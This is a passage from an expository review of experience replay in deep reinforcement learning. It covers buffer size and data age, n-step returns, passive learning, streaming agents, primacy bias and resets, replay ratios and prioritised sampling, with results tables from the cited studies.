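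| Capacity | Oldest data 25 million updates old | 2.5 million | 250,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −74.9% | −78.1% | −70.0% | −31.9% |
| 316,228 | −76.6% | −73.9% | −57.4% | +12.4% |
| 1,000,000 | −77.4% | −56.8% | 0 | +16.9% |
| 3,162,278 | −72.1% | −16.7% | +13.0% | not run |
| 10,000,000 | −54.6% | +28.7% | +18.3% | not run |

Scores mostly rise as buffer capacity grows and as the data gets fresher. Fedus and colleagues suggest that a larger buffer covers more states and actions, so the network is less likely to overfit a few of them. They also suggest that fresher data comes from the parts of the game that a better policy reaches, where accurate predictions are most useful.

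Capacity and age together determine the replay ratio, the number of updates per new transition. Every agent made the same number of updates, so agents with different replay ratios collected different amounts of experience. The agent with the worst score, −78.1%, made 25 updates per new transition and collected a hundredth of the baseline's experience. Moving right or down in the table always means more experience, and some of both trends must come from that.

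Increasing capacity and age tenfold together leaves the replay ratio unchanged, so comparing settings this way holds the amount of play constant. At the standard ratio of 0.25, one such increase takes the score from −31.9% to 0, and a second takes it to +28.7%. At a tenth of that ratio, one such increase moves the score only from +16.9% to +18.3%. At ten times the standard ratio, two successive increases take it from −70.0% to −56.8% and then to −54.6%. Extra capacity therefore helps a lot at the standard ratio, even though it brings older data, and much less at the other two. The benefit of fresh data is harder to isolate, since at a given capacity the only way to make the data fresher is to play more.

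Fresher data lowered scores in two cases, against the general trend. With the smallest buffer, cutting the age of the oldest data from 25 million updates to 2.5 million moved the score from −74.9% to −78.1%, a small change between two very poor results. With the largest buffer, cutting it from 2.5 million to 250,000 lowered the median gain from 28.7% to 18.3%. Fedus and colleagues trace this second drop to two games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The size of the drop is uncertain. When they resampled the three runs per game, the two gains came out at 24.7% and 17.6%, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 2.9 points.

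It is unclear why recent data works badly in these two games. The agents with fresher data played ten times as much as those with older data, so too little play can't be the reason. One possible reason is that a rewarding transition leaves their buffer after 250,000 updates instead of 2.5 million, so the learner has about a tenth as many chances to draw it. Prioritised replay would offset some of this by favouring surprising transitions. Nobody tested this explanation, and the agents may instead have stopped visiting the right places once their policies had changed.

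### Why a larger buffer helped Rainbow and not DQN

When Fedus and colleagues raised the buffer's capacity from one million to ten million at the standard replay ratio, Rainbow's median score rose by 28.7% and DQN's by 0.1%. Enlarging the buffer while keeping the age of the oldest data fixed did not help DQN either (−0.4%). To find out which of Rainbow's additions to DQN explained the difference, they added each one to DQN, removed each one from Rainbow, and measured how much each agent gained from the tenfold larger buffer on 20 games.

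| Component | Gain when added to DQN | Gain when removed from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step targets | +24.8% | −2.3% |
| Prioritised replay | +1.5% | +17.3% |
| Adam | −0.6% | +27.0% |
| Distribution of rewards | −3.0% | +26.6% |

Only multi-step targets, usually called $n$-step returns, make the difference in both directions. Where DQN's target has one real reward, a target with $n = 3$, the value in these tests, has three:

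$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_a Q(s_{t+3}, a).$$

$n$-step returns helped even in an extreme case, where Fedus and colleagues trained agents entirely on the stored data of another DQN agent's complete run. This is surprising because theory would predict that $n$-step returns do worse as the data gets older. The second and third rewards depend on actions that an older policy chose, and Rainbow doesn't correct for that, a problem that one-step targets don't have.

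Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations for why $n$-step returns let DQN gain from a larger buffer. The first is that $n$-step returns keep learning stable by giving the network's own prediction less weight, since three-step returns multiply it by $\gamma^3$ instead of $\gamma$. But one-step DQN with the same smaller factor still gained nothing from the larger buffer. The second is that three real rewards make a noisier target than one, and a larger buffer compensates by keeping the mix of data steadier as the policy changes. If so, the gain should shrink in a less random game. When the researchers turned off "sticky actions", a setting that makes the game sometimes repeat the previous action, the gain did shrink, by more for larger $n$. It did not disappear, so noise is at most part of the explanation.

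None of this fully settles the disagreement with Zhang and Sutton. Both studies found that small buffers hurt performance. Cutting Rainbow's buffer to 100,000 transitions at the standard ratio lowered its median score by 24.6% on the 20 games. The studies differ on large buffers, and $n$-step returns can't explain the difference, because Zhang and Sutton's agents used one-step targets, as DQN does. The amount of reuse can't explain it either, since their agents drew each transition about ten times and DQN draws it about eight.

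The length of the runs is a more likely reason. Zhang and Sutton's grid-world runs lasted less than a million steps, so their largest buffer never filled and kept every transition, including the first random moves. The Atari buffer held ten million transitions, a fraction of what the agent collected. A delay of 100,000 steps is also a much larger part of a short run than of a long one. A median change of 0.1% across 20 games could also hide losses in some of them. The two results are compatible if a buffer becomes harmful when it is large relative to the run, but neither study tested this by varying the length of the run.

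### When another agent collects the data

Old data in a buffer comes from earlier versions of the same network, but Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied what happens when a network has no part in collecting its data. Their set-up in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* was modelled on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals saw the same things, but only one controlled where the pair moved. They used two copies of Double DQN, a close relative of DQN, with different random starting weights. The active copy played the game and filled the buffer, and both copies trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive copy played only during testing.

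The passive copy generally failed to learn well from the same data that the active network learned from successfully. Ostrovski and colleagues found this "tandem effect" across 57 Atari games and several smaller tasks. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest value estimates to different actions in more than 75% of states, on average.

The passive network probably plays worse because it never acts on its own mistakes during training. Suppose moving left is best in some state, but the network wrongly rates moving right a little higher. An active agent with this error would move right, get a poor result and correct its prediction. The passive network learns from its twin's data, in which the twin moves left nearly every time. It therefore has very little data that could correct the error, and it moves right when the researchers let it play.

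Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes, which were targets that include the network's own predictions, gaps in the data, and wrong generalisation into those gaps. To test the first, they gave the passive network its twin's targets, so both trained on the same inputs and targets. The passive network stopped overestimating values, but the difference between the two networks' scores shrank only slightly. Feeding the network's own predictions back into the targets therefore worsens the problem but is not its root cause.

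Gaps in the data matter more. The passive agent did relatively better when its twin made more random moves, which show the results of actions the twin would otherwise avoid. Randomness in the game itself did not help, because it does not make the twin try different actions. A larger buffer for the passive agent mostly delayed its decline. Training it more on the same data made it worse, so the problem was not simply a lack of training.

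Evidence for the third cause came from an experiment in which the passive agent shared all but the last layer of its network with its active twin. The passive agent then did as well as the twin. In CartPole, a simple control task, the performance gap between the two agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones.

In a harsher version of the experiment, one agent trained normally and was then copied. The original was frozen but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy started with a good policy, and all of its data came from that policy, yet its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. This rules out different starting weights as the cause. It also rules out the age of the data in the usual sense, because the policy that generated the data never changed. The copy's policy drifted as it trained, and it received no new data showing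 the results of that drift.

When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. Ordinary replay may work with so much old data because, as long as the agent keeps playing, some of each batch reflects its recent mistakes. Agents can also learn from another agent's data alone if there is enough of it. Ostrovski and colleagues note that earlier work succeeded with the record of an entire training run, about 200 times what their buffer held, and they suspect that dataset size explains the difference.

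### Learners that keep no buffer

Some recent agents don't reuse old data. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Parallelised Q-Network, or PQN, which plays many copies of a game at once for a few steps, trains on those steps, and discards them. The copies are in different situations, so each batch is varied even without old data. PQN also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard mean and spread, and $\lambda$-returns, which blend multi-step targets of different lengths. Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalisation, with a mild penalty on large weights, makes this kind of learning converge if the network is wide enough, even on off-policy data.

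On Atari, PQN needed an extra 100 million frames to reach Rainbow's median score. It was still about 50 times faster, because Rainbow takes around three days per game. When Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a buffer of a million transitions, its final score stayed the same and training took about six times as long, so the parallel games had made replay redundant for this agent. PQN did much worse with one-step targets. Multi-step targets therefore seem to matter for learning without a buffer as well as for benefiting from a large one.

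PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 games and fell short mainly in those that are hard to explore. The PQN paper attributes this to its simple random exploration, but Rainbow struggled with recent data in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which suggests that the lack of old data could also contribute. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN with a different image-processing network.

A physical robot can't run many copies of itself. For that case, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, developed Stream-X, a set of methods that update the network once per step and then discard the transition. To show how much standard algorithms depend on stored data, they first cut the buffer to a single transition in DQN, in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a replay-based method for robot control, and in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which normally trains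 on short batches of fresh data. On 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, all three stayed close to random play, even with the best of 30 configurations for each task. Median scores were also poor with small and moderate buffers, and improved with larger ones, though not with every increase in size.

Stream-X replaces the buffer with several safeguards. It rescales observations and rewards, applies layer normalisation, starts with most connections at zero, and limits how far any weight can move in one update. Most of its versions also keep an eligibility trace, a fading sum of the recent gradients:

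$$z_t = \gamma\lambda z_{t-1} + g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the current prediction, the direction in which moving the weights raises it. The update is the TD error times $z_t$, so each error also corrects the predictions that led up to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, a prediction from ten steps ago gets about a tenth as much correction as the current one. The trace carries corrections back along the path the agent has just taken, but it can't correct predictions from an episode last week. The safeguards that matter vary by task. In the Atari game *Frostbite*, removing almost any of them hurt performance badly, while in *Enduro* only removing the limit on updates made much difference.

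In a 2026 revision, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether a learner that stores no old data adapts better when conditions change. A simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between high and very low grip every two million steps. SAC, with a buffer of a million transitions, learned well on the first floor, collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. The streaming agent, which stores no old data, recovered after each switch and improved each time it returned to a floor. Stale data probably contributed to SAC's initial collapse, but by halfway through each period its buffer held only data from the current floor, so something else must have kept it from recovering. Smaller buffers helped in some periods but did not solve the problem. Loss of plasticity is a possible cause, but this experiment did not test for it.

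Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) found more limited benefits in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*. They trained simulated robots with PPO and then switched to streaming updates. When they disabled a walking robot's leg, made the floor slippery or moved the goals, streaming raised success rates by up to 90% over the original policy. With robot arms that handle objects, performance declined over time and recovery was weaker. They compared streaming with PPO-style methods that keep no long-term buffer, so the study provides little evidence about replay itself.

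Researchers disagree about whether streaming wastes data. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) credits Stream-X with ending the argument that it does. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) call streaming agents severely inefficient, because the network learns little from a reward signal about a transition it sees only once. They added a second task, predicting the network's own internal representation of the next five states. On 26 Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, this raised Stream-X's average over the middle half of results from 0.23 to 0.37 after 40 million frames, and from 0.44 to 0.56 after 100 million. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but two other streaming agents also improved. For one of them, a streaming version of DQN, the extra task raised the score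 from 0.12 to 0.22, while a buffer of five transitions raised it only to 0.13.

Elsayed and colleagues' results support a middle position. Stream-X often matched the standard algorithms given the same amount of experience, but either SAC with a full buffer or PPO scored highest on 31 of the 50 control tasks. The size of the gap also depends on how often the replay agent reuses its data. DQN draws each transition only about eight times, and an agent that reused its data more could score higher if the extra reuse did not damage its learning.

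## Experiments on how often early data is reused

Extra reuse often damages learning, and the damage can start while the buffer is still almost empty. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and ran two experiments on it with SAC. This algorithm trains a critic network to predict the value of actions and an actor network to choose the actions the critic rates highest. In both experiments, the agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run.

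### Heavy priming and the data swap

In a test called heavy priming, the agent collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on them, then returned to normal training with one update per step. If each batch held 256 transitions, a common size for SAC, each of the first 100 was drawn about 256,000 times. In an ordinary run of a million steps, the 1,000th transition is drawn about 1,770 times. The primed agent never recovered, even after training on almost a million new transitions.

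Training after the priming was normal, so the early updates must have caused the failure. The heavy priming experiment does not show how. An agent that plays badly also collects poor data, so the later transitions may have contained nothing useful.

Nikishin and colleagues used a data swap to test whether an agent's failure came from its stored data or its weights. They trained an agent with nine updates per step from the start, and it performed poorly. They then gave the failed agent's buffer to an identical agent with fresh weights. Over ten runs, the new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the data was good enough to learn from and the problem was in the failed agent's weights. Nine updates per step is also a setting someone might use in practice, unlike 100,000 updates on 100 transitions.

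The swap doesn't show whether early data does harm because it comes first or only because there is so little of it. The new agent started with a large buffer, so it never trained repeatedly on a handful of transitions. It also collected its own data, which mattered a great deal in Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiments, so the old buffer might not have been enough by itself.

Nikishin and colleagues found a similar failure in DrQ, an agent that learns robot control from images. In one task, the agent has to swing up a pole and gets no reward until the pole is nearly upright. In a failed run, the agent made no progress, even though about 2% of the episodes in its buffer had reached the goal and earned the reward.

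### Resets

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose resetting the agent at regular intervals. They tested this on SAC, DrQ, and SPR, an Atari agent that also learns to predict its own future internal representations. SPR played Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games.

The scores below are averages over the middle half of results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. On Atari, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches human performance. On the robot tasks, the highest possible score is 1,000.

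| Agent and benchmark | Weights re-initialised | Steps between resets | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100k | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, 10 robot tasks | All | 200,000 | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, 19 robot tasks | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The gain for SAC is the least certain because its two intervals overlap. For SPR, scores rose in 18 games and fell in 8. SPR's plain average rose much more, from 0.58 to 0.91, but over half of that increase came from one game, *Up N Down*.

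Each figure in the table is the agent's best result across several replay ratios and target lengths, so the two columns can come from different settings. The results for SAC with one-step targets show how much this matters.

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, SAC scored lower with resets than without them. The score of 501 came from an agent that makes one update per step, while the 656 came from an agent that makes nine and also uses three-step targets. Resets seem to help mainly by making heavy reuse possible, which requires many more updates.

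A reset discards the policy, so recovery depends on the buffer. The new weights can start training immediately on everything the agent has stored, and the recovered agent can then surpass its old level by collecting better data. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, SAC at 32 updates per step regained its old score within a few thousand steps on a simulated cheetah-running task.

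At that rate, 3,000 steps come to 96,000 updates, nearly as many as in heavy priming. About that many updates ruined an agent when they were made on 100 transitions, but restored one when they were made on a buffer of 200,000 or more. The damage therefore depends on how much data the updates are spread over, as well as on how many there are.

The DrQ results also suggest that the harm persists in the weights after the early data has left the buffer. DrQ's buffer held only the latest 100,000 transitions, and the first reset came at step 200,000, so the re-initialised layers never trained on the agent's earliest data. The layers they replaced had trained on it heavily.

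Nikishin and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Resetting DrQ to its original random weights worked almost as well as drawing new ones, so the problem was not an unlucky starting point. Clearing only the optimiser's running averages made almost no difference. Two standard remedies for overfitting did not help either, which suggests that the primacy bias is not ordinary overfitting. SAC scored 412 with a penalty on large weights and 219 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

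### Overfitting or runaway values

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argue that the targets are mostly at fault. SAC's target for a stored transition includes the critic's value for whatever action the actor would now take in the next state. When the buffer is small, the agent has probably never tried that action there, so no stored reward can correct the critic if its estimate is too high. The high estimate raises the target, which raises the critic's other predictions. The actor then shifts towards the actions with the most inflated values, which raises the next targets further. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the Adam optimiser makes this worse, because its momentum keeps pushing the weights in the direction of recent updates.

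The two explanations imply different errors. A network that has overfitted its early data should predict well on that data and badly on other data. If its value estimates have diverged, its predictions should be wrong even for transitions it has trained on thousands of times.

To check, Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment in a task where a robot finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. The predicted values for the stored transitions started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. Rewards in this task are at most 1 per step, so with a discount of 0.99 the true values can't be much above 100. With more priming, the values grew larger and the agent took longer to start learning, but many runs recovered. That differs from the earlier result, perhaps because the task was simpler and the agent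 had ten times as many transitions to train on.

They then looked for a way to stop the values from running away without changing the data or the number of updates. Before the critic's last layer, they rescaled its internal features $x$ to length 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert_2}.$$

Only the last layer can then set the size of the predictions, so inflated features can't make an error grow. The agent still made 100,000 updates on the same small amount of data, but its values stayed at about the right level, and it started learning as soon as the priming ended. If overfitting that data had caused the earlier failure, the agent should have failed again.

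This is good evidence that runaway values caused the failure in the finger task, although limiting the features could also reduce overfitting. A different intervention also suggests that runaway values were the cause. When the researchers penalised the actor during priming for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer, the values still grew, but much less, as expected if untried actions start the problem.

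Repeated replay can also inflate values when no untried action is involved. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen in Atari agents. Suppose the agent moves left and earns a point. The next screen looks almost the same, so training on the transition also raises the value of moving left there. That value then enters the target for the first move, and each replay pushes it higher. In the worst case, it approaches the value of earning the reward at every step forever, which is 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99. Chen and colleagues broke the loop by preventing the target from using the same action again after a reward. This clearly raised scores in *Alien* but made little difference in three other games.

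The best evidence for overfitting comes from agents that learn from images. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) primed such an agent with 100,000 updates on 2,000 transitions, which severely slowed its later learning. Most of the harm disappeared when they used data augmentation, which makes small random changes to each image so that the network rarely sees the same input twice. Augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, but it might also keep value estimates from growing far too large, so the result fits either explanation.

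Runaway values also occur in normal training, and not only at the start. Hussing and colleagues trained five SAC agents to make a simulated humanoid run, using 32 updates per step, and the agents' values grew out of control at seemingly arbitrary times. The researchers conclude that the risk depends less on how much experience an agent has than on how well its buffer covers the possible states and actions. This would explain the result of the data swap, because the new agent's buffer already covered many states and actions. If they are right, early data does harm mainly because it is scarce, and the name "primacy bias" is a little misleading.

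Resets still helped after normalisation had fixed the values. Across 15 robot tasks, SAC with normalised features did about as well with 8 updates per step as SAC with resets did with 32. With 32 updates per step, the normalised version's average score fell slightly. Resetting only its actor recovered much of the loss, and resetting both the actor and the critic gave the best average score. Heavy reuse must therefore do some damage that normalisation does not prevent, part of it in the actor, but the researchers did not identify it.

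In one set of tasks, in which the agent controls a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random play, while SAC with normalised features learned well even with a single update per step. Hussing and colleagues think a reset can help only if the agent earned some reward before losing its weights, because otherwise the buffer contains little useful data to relearn from.

### How far designers have pushed reuse

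Resets soon became a standard part of agents designed for heavy reuse. D'Oro and colleagues extended them to higher replay ratios, and by late 2023 Ma, Li and colleagues called continual resets the most effective remedy for the problems of a high ratio. BBF, an Atari agent from 2023, combines heavy reuse with resets and regularisation. Chen and colleagues list its score on Atari 100k as 1.045, slightly above human level and more than twice the 0.478 of SPR with resets. The two agents differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reuse.

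Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured what extra reuse buys. They trained SAC and two newer algorithms on 12 simulated-robot tasks and recorded how much data each needed to reach a given score. Writing $r$ for the replay ratio, they found that the amount of data closely follows

$$D(r) = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{r}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D_{\min}$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. More reuse always saves some data, but the agent can never get by on less than $D_{\min}$.

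Suppose $D_{\min}$ is 100,000 transitions, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the other term comes to 200,000 at one update per step. The agent then needs 300,000 transitions at a ratio of 1, 200,000 at a ratio of 4, and 150,000 at a ratio of 16. Raising the ratio from 1 to 16 halves the data needed but requires eight times as many updates (2.4 million instead of 300,000). This trade makes sense for a physical robot, whose experience is slow to collect, but much less sense in a fast simulator.

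The smooth curve seems to contradict the collapse of SAC at high ratios in the reset experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that Rybkin and colleagues adjusted other settings along with the ratio. The best batch size and learning rate both fell as the ratio rose, and settings tuned for a ratio of 2 gave worse results at other ratios, especially high ones. Nikishin and colleagues generally kept the default settings, so some of the damage they saw may have come from batches and learning rates that were too large.

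The smaller batches also limit how much reuse increases. The average number of draws per transition is the replay ratio times the batch size, so if the best batch size fell in exact proportion to the ratio, the learner would make more updates but draw each transition as often as before. Rybkin and colleagues similarly explain that large batches make the network train repeatedly on the same data and overfit it. They link the lower learning rate to plasticity, because large steps make the weights grow, and large weights tend to go with a loss of plasticity.

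Their fitted curves also predicted the results of runs outside the range used for fitting. When they combined data and computation into a single budget, the best replay ratio fell as the budget grew, so a ratio tuned in short runs may be too high for long ones. The study used fairly small networks and did not examine how often to reset. No theory explains why the curves take this form.

A designer with more computation available can also use a bigger network. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* kept network size fixed, but a follow-up, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), varied it together with the replay ratio. For the same amount of computation, agents needed substantially less data to reach the target score when designers increased both the replay ratio and network size than when they increased only one.

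### Changing the reuse itself

Resets and normalisation let an agent cope with heavy reuse. Another approach is to reuse data less during the period when reuse does the most harm. Ma, Li and colleagues looked for that period by switching data augmentation on or off partway through training. Switching it off did no harm once the critic had recovered from its early difficulties, but switching it on late did not rescue an agent that had trained without it. They concluded that the early phase determines whether the agent will learn, and that later losses of plasticity are mostly harmless if the agent has only one task.

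Their adaptive replay ratio starts at 0.5 and later rises to 2. Every 50 episodes, the program measures the share of the critic's units that are active, a rough sign of plasticity. Once this share changes by less than 0.001 between checks, the program treats the early phase as over and raises the ratio. The table shows scores after two million steps, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Fixed at 0.5 | Fixed at 2 | Fixed at 2, with resets | Adaptive, 0.5 then 2 |
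|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 828 | 793 | 885 | 880 |
| Walker Run | 710 | 709 | 749 | 758 |
| Quadruped Run | 579 | 417 | 511 | 784 |

The adaptive ratio beat both fixed ratios in all three tasks, but it clearly beat resets only in Quadruped Run. In that task, the switch came after 0.55 to 1.2 million steps, depending on the run. On average, the adaptive agent made about a third fewer updates than the agent with a fixed ratio of 2, so its better results did not come from more training. On 17 Atari games, it averaged 56% of human level, compared with 42% at a fixed ratio of 0.5 and 35% at 2.

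These comparisons don't include an agent that raises its ratio at a time fixed in advance. The benefit may therefore come from starting low and finishing high, and measuring active units may add little. However, switching times varied widely in Quadruped Run, so a good fixed time would be hard to guess.

Sample weight decay changes which data the learner reuses but not the number of updates. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) base it on how a growing buffer dilutes new data. Suppose the buffer holds $k$ episodes and the network has already fitted the first $k-1$ as well as it can. On average, the old data then no longer pushes the weights, so the only push comes from the newest episode, which makes up $1/k$ of the buffer. After 10 episodes, the push from new data is a tenth of its full strength, and after 1,000 it is a thousandth.

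The argument assumes that the network fits the old data completely and that the targets don't change. In practice the targets keep changing, so old data also has some influence on the updates. Adam also rescales its steps, so a small gradient doesn't always lead to a small update. The $1/k$ rule is probably best read as a description of how little influence new data has.

To counter this, Wu and colleagues give each transition a weight that falls in a straight line with its age, down to a minimum:

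$$w = \max\left(w_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{\text{age}}{T}\right).$$

The learner draws transitions in proportion to these weights. For SAC, $T$ is 80,000 steps and the minimum weight is 0.1. In a buffer of a million transitions, the newest 72,000 then get about 30% of the draws, compared with 7% under uniform sampling.

In the humanoid running task, this raised SAC's score from 190 to 229. A reversed version that favoured old data did worse than uniform sampling, so uneven weighting alone does not explain the gain. The gain was at least 17% at every replay ratio tested (1, 2 and 5) and peaked at 30% with five updates per step. It did not depend on careful tuning, since all 25 combinations of $T$ and the minimum weight that Wu and colleagues tried beat uniform sampling on average.

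Other decay curves did worse than uniform sampling. An exponential curve scored 187 and a squared version of the straight line scored 133. Wu and colleagues blame this on forgetting too aggressively, but their formulas don't fit that explanation well. Their exponential has a time constant of 1. If that means one step, every transition reaches the minimum weight after three steps and the sampling is almost uniform, which would explain why the score was close to that of uniform sampling.

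The squared curve's result is harder to explain. With the same settings and a buffer of 100,000 transitions, 51% of its draws come from the newest 20,000, compared with 41% for the straight line. With a buffer of a million, the figure is about 13% for both. It would be surprising if such a small difference cut the score by 42%. The experiment used one task and apparently few runs, so the ranking of the curves is much less certain than the benefit of favouring recent data, which Korniak and colleagues also found.

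The adaptive ratio and sample weight decay act at different times. When the buffer holds only 1,000 transitions, sample weight decay gives the oldest one a weight of 0.99, so it offers almost no protection against the damage that heavy priming causes. Wu and colleagues report that its effect appears in the middle and late stages of training. The adaptive ratio protects the early phase but does not stop new data from being diluted later. The two could work well together, but neither paper tests the combination.

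None of these methods gives a replay ratio that works everywhere. Chen and colleagues tested ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four Atari games, with every other setting fixed. Performance improved up to a ratio of about 4 in *Alien* and *Amidar*, and up to 8 in *BankHeist*. In *Breakout*, performance was best at a low ratio and got worse as reuse increased. Chen and colleagues suggest that rewards are rarer in *BankHeist*, so the agent gains more from replaying the few it finds.

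Their agent already had several safeguards, including automatic resets of any layer in which a few weights had grown much larger than the rest. It checked for such layers only at intervals, so at a ratio of 8 a lot of damage could build up between checks. Checking more often might raise the best ratio in some of the games. This experiment also held batch size and learning rate fixed, although Rybkin and colleagues found that the best values of both change with the ratio. The differences between games could therefore partly reflect how well those settings suited each one.

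## Experiments on prioritised sampling

Prioritised replay changes which stored transitions the learner draws without changing the number of updates. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues added it to two Atari agents, DQN and a variant called Double DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. They tried the proportional rule described earlier, which uses the size of the TD error, and a rank-based rule, which uses only a transition's position in a list sorted by error. They kept the original agents' settings except for the learning rate, which they cut to a quarter of its original value because transitions with large errors cause larger updates. In the table, 0% is random play and 100% is human level.

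| Agent | Rule | Median score, uniform | Median score, prioritised | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Rank-based | 48% | 106% | 41 of 49 |
| Double DQN | Rank-based | 111% | 113% | 38 of 57 |
| Double DQN | Proportional | 111% | 128% | 42 of 57 |

Each test episode began from a position in a human player's game, so an agent could not score well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. Prioritised sampling made learning about twice as fast. The rank-based rule more than doubled DQN's median score but raised Double DQN's by only two points, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the rest of the agent.

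Some of the gain may come from sampling recent data more often. Schaul and colleagues noticed that recent transitions tend to have larger errors, since the network has had more chances to correct the older ones. Prioritising large errors therefore also favours recent data, which Wu and colleagues and Korniak and colleagues found helpful by itself in their experiments. The Atari comparison doesn't separate the effect of recency from the effect of prioritising large errors.

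A smaller experiment shows more directly how priority changes what a network learns from. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the examples of 0 to 4 from a set of handwritten digits, trained a classifier on the rest, and tested it on a balanced set. Sampling images according to their last error brought the classifier's accuracy close to that of a network whose loss gave the rare digits 100 times the weight. The high-error images were rare but correctly labelled. Schaul and colleagues warned that TD error is a poor guide to priority when rewards are noisy, but their Atari games were nearly deterministic, so they hardly tested this.

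### A chain with one reward

Many later agents use prioritised replay, and Ma and colleagues have applied it to language-model rollouts, but follow-up tests gave mixed results. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) therefore returns to a task where prioritisation should help. An agent starts at the left end of a chain of 50 states and steps left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right end, which ends the episode, and no reward otherwise.

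In the first experiments, the agent moves at random, and the learner only has to predict the discounted reward from each state. Episodes average about 2,400 steps, so a buffer of 8,000 transitions holds about three rewarded transitions. With batches of eight, uniform sampling draws one of these about once every 300 updates.

Panahi and colleagues compared uniform sampling with three prioritised methods. Naive priority draws transitions strictly in proportion to their last TD error. The full method, from Schaul and colleagues, softens the priorities, corrects for uneven sampling and mixes in a few uniform draws. The third method bases its priorities on an estimate of the expected TD error.

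With a lookup table, which stores a separate value for each state, all three prioritised methods learned faster than uniform sampling. Naive priority first drew mostly the rewarding transition and then moved back along the chain, an efficient order for spreading the reward. With a small neural network, the full method and the expected-error method had a smaller lead over uniform sampling. Under naive priority, the network's prediction error rose sharply early in training before falling.

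Panahi and colleagues suspect a feedback loop between priority, generalisation and the network's own targets. The rewarding transitions have the largest errors, so naive priority draws them repeatedly. In a tabular learner, this changes only the value of the state next to the goal. A network uses the same weights for every state, so it also raises its predictions for states further back. These predictions are too high, because the true values fall from about 0.88 next to the goal to 0.24 ten steps away and 0.03 halfway along the chain. The inflated predictions then enter the targets for the states behind them. Transitions from those states have large TD errors too, so the learner draws them more often, and the overestimate spreads towards the start.

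To test this explanation, the researchers computed the targets with an older copy of the network, as DQN does, and varied how often they refreshed the copy. The spike was largest when they refreshed the copy at every update, which is the same as having no copy. The spike was smaller when they refreshed it every 100 updates and smaller still at every 500, when the learned values looked much like those in the table.

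An inflated prediction can't enter a target until the next refresh. In the meantime it produces a large TD error, so prioritised sampling should help correct it. However, correct values also can't spread until a refresh. At one state per refresh, the reward would take almost 25,000 of the 80,000 updates to propagate across the chain. This delay explains why even the slowest refresh gave only a minor improvement over uniform sampling.

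Two simpler explanations, outdated priorities and duplicates within a batch, did not account for the spike. Recomputing all stored priorities every ten steps did not reduce it, and preventing duplicates did not remove it, although larger batches made it smaller.

Panahi and colleagues then added zero-mean noise to the final reward. Naive priority did badly even after tuning, while the full method coped well, probably because of its correction and its uniform draws. The expected-error method did better than naive priority but was less robust than the full method. It trains a second estimator to predict the TD error in each state and uses that prediction as the priority. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the network already predicts 5. Every TD error is then 5 or −5, so naive priority keeps drawing the transition. The expected error is zero, so the expected-error method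 gives the transition low priority. *Predictive PER* (2020) had also used a network to predict TD errors, because outliers and sudden spikes in priority reduced the variety of the training data and destabilised DQN.

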